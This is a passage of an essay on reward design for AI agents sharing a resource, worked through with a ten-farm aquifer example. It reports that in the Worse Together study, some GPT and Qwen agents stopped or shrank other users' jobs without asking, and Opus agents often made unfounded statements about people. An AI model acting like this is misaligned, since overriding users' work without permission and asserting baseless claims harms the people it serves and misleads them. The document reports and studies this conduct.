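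γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world. Each V is a guess at how much reward somebody else could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The weight α₂ is called a caring coefficient, and γ is the discount factor. This term protects what other people could still do later, whereas the impact penalties of Turner and Krakovna mostly protect what the agent could do.

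The idea was tested in a small simulated workshop with a single key. In one version, two agents work at the same time, and the second can't finish its job unless the first returns the key.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

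Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second's reward a weight just above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which only moves 8 units of reward from itself to the other. In the version where the agents work one after the other, a high weight made the first agent haul extra materials for its successor, even though it lost more reward than the successor gained.

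Small courtesies, like returning a key, are easier to get from an agent than reduced pumping. On the ten farms, a weight of 0.011 on each neighbour would reduce total pumping by less than 0.3 units, because a farm loses some crop for every unit it leaves in the ground.

Alamdari and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the guesses. In one example, agents enter a room from different places to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. Maximising the expected value puts the doll close to most of the others, while maximising the worst case makes the farthest agent's walk as short as possible. If the agent is penalised only for harm compared with the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was. This penalty would work poorly for an aquifer if the water table is already low, since the agent would gain nothing by letting it recover.

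### Agents that dislike inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal results:

reward = own payoff − envy × (how far others are ahead, on average) − guilt × (how far it is ahead of others, on average)

Envy and guilt each have a fixed weight. Because agents in a game earn rewards at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared each agent's running total, in which older rewards count for less and less.

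Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Guilt worked well in this game, and two of the five agents regularly cleaned. In Harvest, which resembles the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, envy worked better. Agents could fine one another, and each fine took 1 from the reward of the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target's. One envious agent per group was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined those that took too much. But the fines wasted a huge amount of reward. Guilt worked only if nearly every agent had it, because agents without it exploited those with it.

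The envy and guilt signals both worked as early warnings. An agent that strips a tree gets more reward than the others right away, long before the lost apples matter. Delaying either signal removed its benefit.

Inequity aversion can keep the ten farms pumping similar amounts, but it doesn't determine how much water they leave. Ten profit maximisers each pump 5.71 units and earn 19.6, so with equal earnings, neither envy nor guilt affects their rewards. With the settings that worked best for Hughes and colleagues (envy 5, guilt 0.05), any common level between about 5.70 and 5.95 units is stable. The farms could end up pumping slightly more than before, because a farm that cut back would earn less than the others. Guilt would have to be at least 0.9 to hold everyone at 4 units, and even then the farms could just as well settle at 5.

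### Sharing the reward itself

A weight on the neighbours changes how an agent plans, but the neighbours don't pay for its restraint. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose that agents bind themselves to share what they earn. Each of n agents keeps a share s and splits the rest equally:

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards

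They then calculate how much of its own reward an agent can keep and still do better by cooperating. In a two-player game, for example, acting selfishly might bring a player 1, while cooperating gives the other player 3. If both keep less than three-quarters of their rewards, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. With ten players and the same 3 split among the other nine, the limit drops to a quarter.

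Players can keep more of their reward if the effects are local. In a ring where each player's influence halves with every step of distance, sharing with the two adjacent players is enough, and everyone can keep about 43% however large the ring gets. This is encouraging for aquifers, since a well usually lowers the water level most nearby.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tested reward sharing among seven learning agents in an apple-harvesting game. They started with agents that had learned to strip the trees, then lowered the share of its own rewards that each agent kept. The group's average harvest was 208 when agents kept 46%, 295 at 33%, and 540 at 29%. Lowering the share further did not improve the harvest. Even then, one agent alone would have collected more than all seven did together.

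If the ten farms each kept 29% of their profit, they would still pump 51 units. They would pump 40 only if each kept 10%, which is the same as putting full weight on everyone. An owner who keeps a tenth of the profit has little reason to work harder, and researchers see a similar problem in "lazy" agents that learn from a team's total reward. A contract that charges for each unit pumped also results in 40 units, and it lets a farm keep what it earns from better farming.

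Transfers also need a binding agreement and a currency that all the parties value equally. Willis and colleagues suggest a real-world example in which fishing nations would each give part of their fishing profits to the others. Ten maize farms could perhaps do the same, but a wetland has no profits to exchange.

### One agent for everybody, or one each?

A district could also have one agent act for all ten farms. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using one coordinator for all users with giving each user a separate agent. It tested up to five language models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted more of something than was available.

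The table below shows results for Claude Opus 5, either as a share of the best possible result or as the share of cases handled successfully. The separate agents in this table could message each other.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
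| Test machines before a software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| A group's food order or booking | About twice the separate agents' rate | – | 79% of failed runs rescued, against 46% by simply rerunning them |

Without messages, the agents sharing the computing budget reached only 7%. In the clinic, though, agents did better without messages than with them (81.0% against 69.5% where both ran), probably because they could already see the calendar and shared patient notes.

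Open greed caused surprisingly little of this. When the shared resource was a computing budget, many agents did nothing. As the group grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Other agents spent the budget on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group's total can be high even when individual users have reason to complain.

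In the clinic, agents tended to offer an urgent patient a later date or a place on the waiting list when they should have moved a routine appointment. For group orders, the trouble was often that the special request hadn't reached the ordering agent's working context when it placed the order. This happened in a third to a half of runs, although the agent had nearly always been sent the request.

The remedies differed accordingly. The computing teams improved when an extra agent was in charge, especially one told to rank jobs by value. The clinic teams improved when instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from other callers. For group orders, software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped much more than naming a leader. The rescue rate was highest when the software also had notes on individual items and owners'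 acknowledgements.

The test-machine setting is the most informative about rewards. Every separate agent there was instructed to get the most valuable set of changes into the release, which is close to a multi-stakeholder reward. The separate agents still did worse than the coordinator. In the hardest of these scenarios, Opus agents reached 65%, and adding a leader without further guidance lowered that to 38%. When the agents learned the release manager's order of priority, they reached 97% without a leader. Similarly, telling ten farms' agents to maximise everybody's profit may achieve little unless they also know what that implies for each well.

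A computing budget that expires in the morning differs from an aquifer. The agents that held back did harm because unused tokens are wasted, whereas a farm agent that does nothing leaves water in the ground.

### Who sets the weights?

If each owner sets the weights for their own agent, the obvious choice is to give the neighbours zero weight, given what happened to the lone considerate farm. For the neighbours to count, the farms would have to agree on the weights or a district would have to impose them.

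Whoever sets the weights decides how much each person's losses matter. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent's shortest route crosses a woman's garden. If the weight on her is 1, the agent walks around the garden. If it is 10, the agent builds a fence, which carries a penalty of 50 and forces a third person to take the long way too. A water district that put a very high weight on one town could harm its farms in a similar way.

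*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving weights to groups as well as individuals, with a vote inside each group to decide what it wants. Irrigators, a town and the people who fish the river could each be a group. But these votes don't settle how much weight the town should get relative to the irrigators. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no formula for combining views is legitimate by itself, and that it matters who took part, in what role, and whether anyone can check afterwards how the system used their views.

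It would help if farmers could read the rule, because they could then at least object to it at a public meeting. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains an AI planner to divide resources among overlapping local pools, then reduces the planner's behaviour to simple, readable rules based on the amount of resource and each user's number of connections.

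### Misreported needs

Once an agent's reward counts other people's payoffs, those people can gain by misstating them. In the two-farm example, farm B could get all 8 units under the sum rule by claiming to earn 4 per unit. Under the worst-off rule, farm A could claim to earn only 1 per unit. It would then get 4 units and actually earn 12, double what it would earn by reporting honestly. Neither lie changes the split under the product rule, because multiplying one farm's payoff by a constant doesn't change which split is best. But farm B can still gain under that rule by claiming that its first 2 units produce nothing, which gets it 5 units instead of 4.

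Lying can be very profitable for an owner in the ten-farm example. Suppose nine agents give full weight to everyone, while the tenth farm's agent counts only that farm's profit. If the tenth farm's owner tells the truth about how much the others' pumping costs the farm, it earns 30.8. If the owner exaggerates that cost tenfold, the other nine agents cut back to 0.5 units each, and the tenth farm pumps 9.6 and earns 55.5. The other nine farms earn about 5.

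AI agents may make such claims unprompted. In the group orders of *Worse Together*, 58% of runs with separate Opus agents contained at least one statement about a person that the agent had no basis for. Another copy of Opus judged the statements, and nobody checked its judgments against those of humans. It isn't known whether these statements made the results worse.

One defence is to estimate how people are faring from what happens to them rather than from what they say. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that can't see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its actions and what follows, then uses the same prediction to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place. In two of the three games they tested, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In the third,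 an apple harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned more in total, but nearly all the extra went to one agent.

The method should work for neighbours who grow the same crop with the same kind of pump. An agent that knows only maize farming would badly misjudge how a falling water table harms a town. For pumping bills, using a meter and a measured water level is simpler and harder to dispute.

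### People who can't report anything yet

Future users can't state their needs, vote on weights or sign a transfer agreement, so somebody has to represent them. Alamdari and colleagues designed their formula for people who arrive after the agent has finished, which makes it a natural starting point. In their later example, a robot cook in a shared kitchen leaves some milk for whoever comes next. A farm's agent could treat the end of each season the same way and count what the remaining water is worth to later users.

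In the earlier example, recharge falls to 30 units in one year. If each of the ten farms pumps 3 units that year, one more unit of pumping would add 3 to their joint profit. If every agent fully counts a future user who loses at least 3 for each unit of overdraft, pumping stops at 30 units. If the loss is only 2, pumping stops at 33.3 units.

Even if a reward counts future losses, discounting can make them too small to end an overdraft. Suppose each unit of overdraft costs a farm 8 in thirty years' time. Counting that loss ends the overdraft at a discount rate of 2% a year, but at 10% the overdraft continues, with the farms pumping 38.5 units.

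Nobody knows who the future users will be, either. There might be a 10% chance that they are a town that loses 20 for each missing unit, and a 90% chance that they are farms that have gone back to rain-fed crops and lose nothing. The expected loss is 2 per missing unit. Agents that use this average pump 33.3 units, while agents that plan for the worst case pump 30.

Koster and colleagues' learned allocator represented the future more simply. Its objective was the players' total earnings over all rounds, which rewarded it for keeping the pool going. That works when the same people return each round and the resource regrows. If an aquifer gets almost no recharge, adding up profits over time only determines how fast to empty it. The worst-off rule doesn't help either, because a fixed stock divided equally among endless generations leaves each with practically nothing, so someone has to decide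 how many generations to count.
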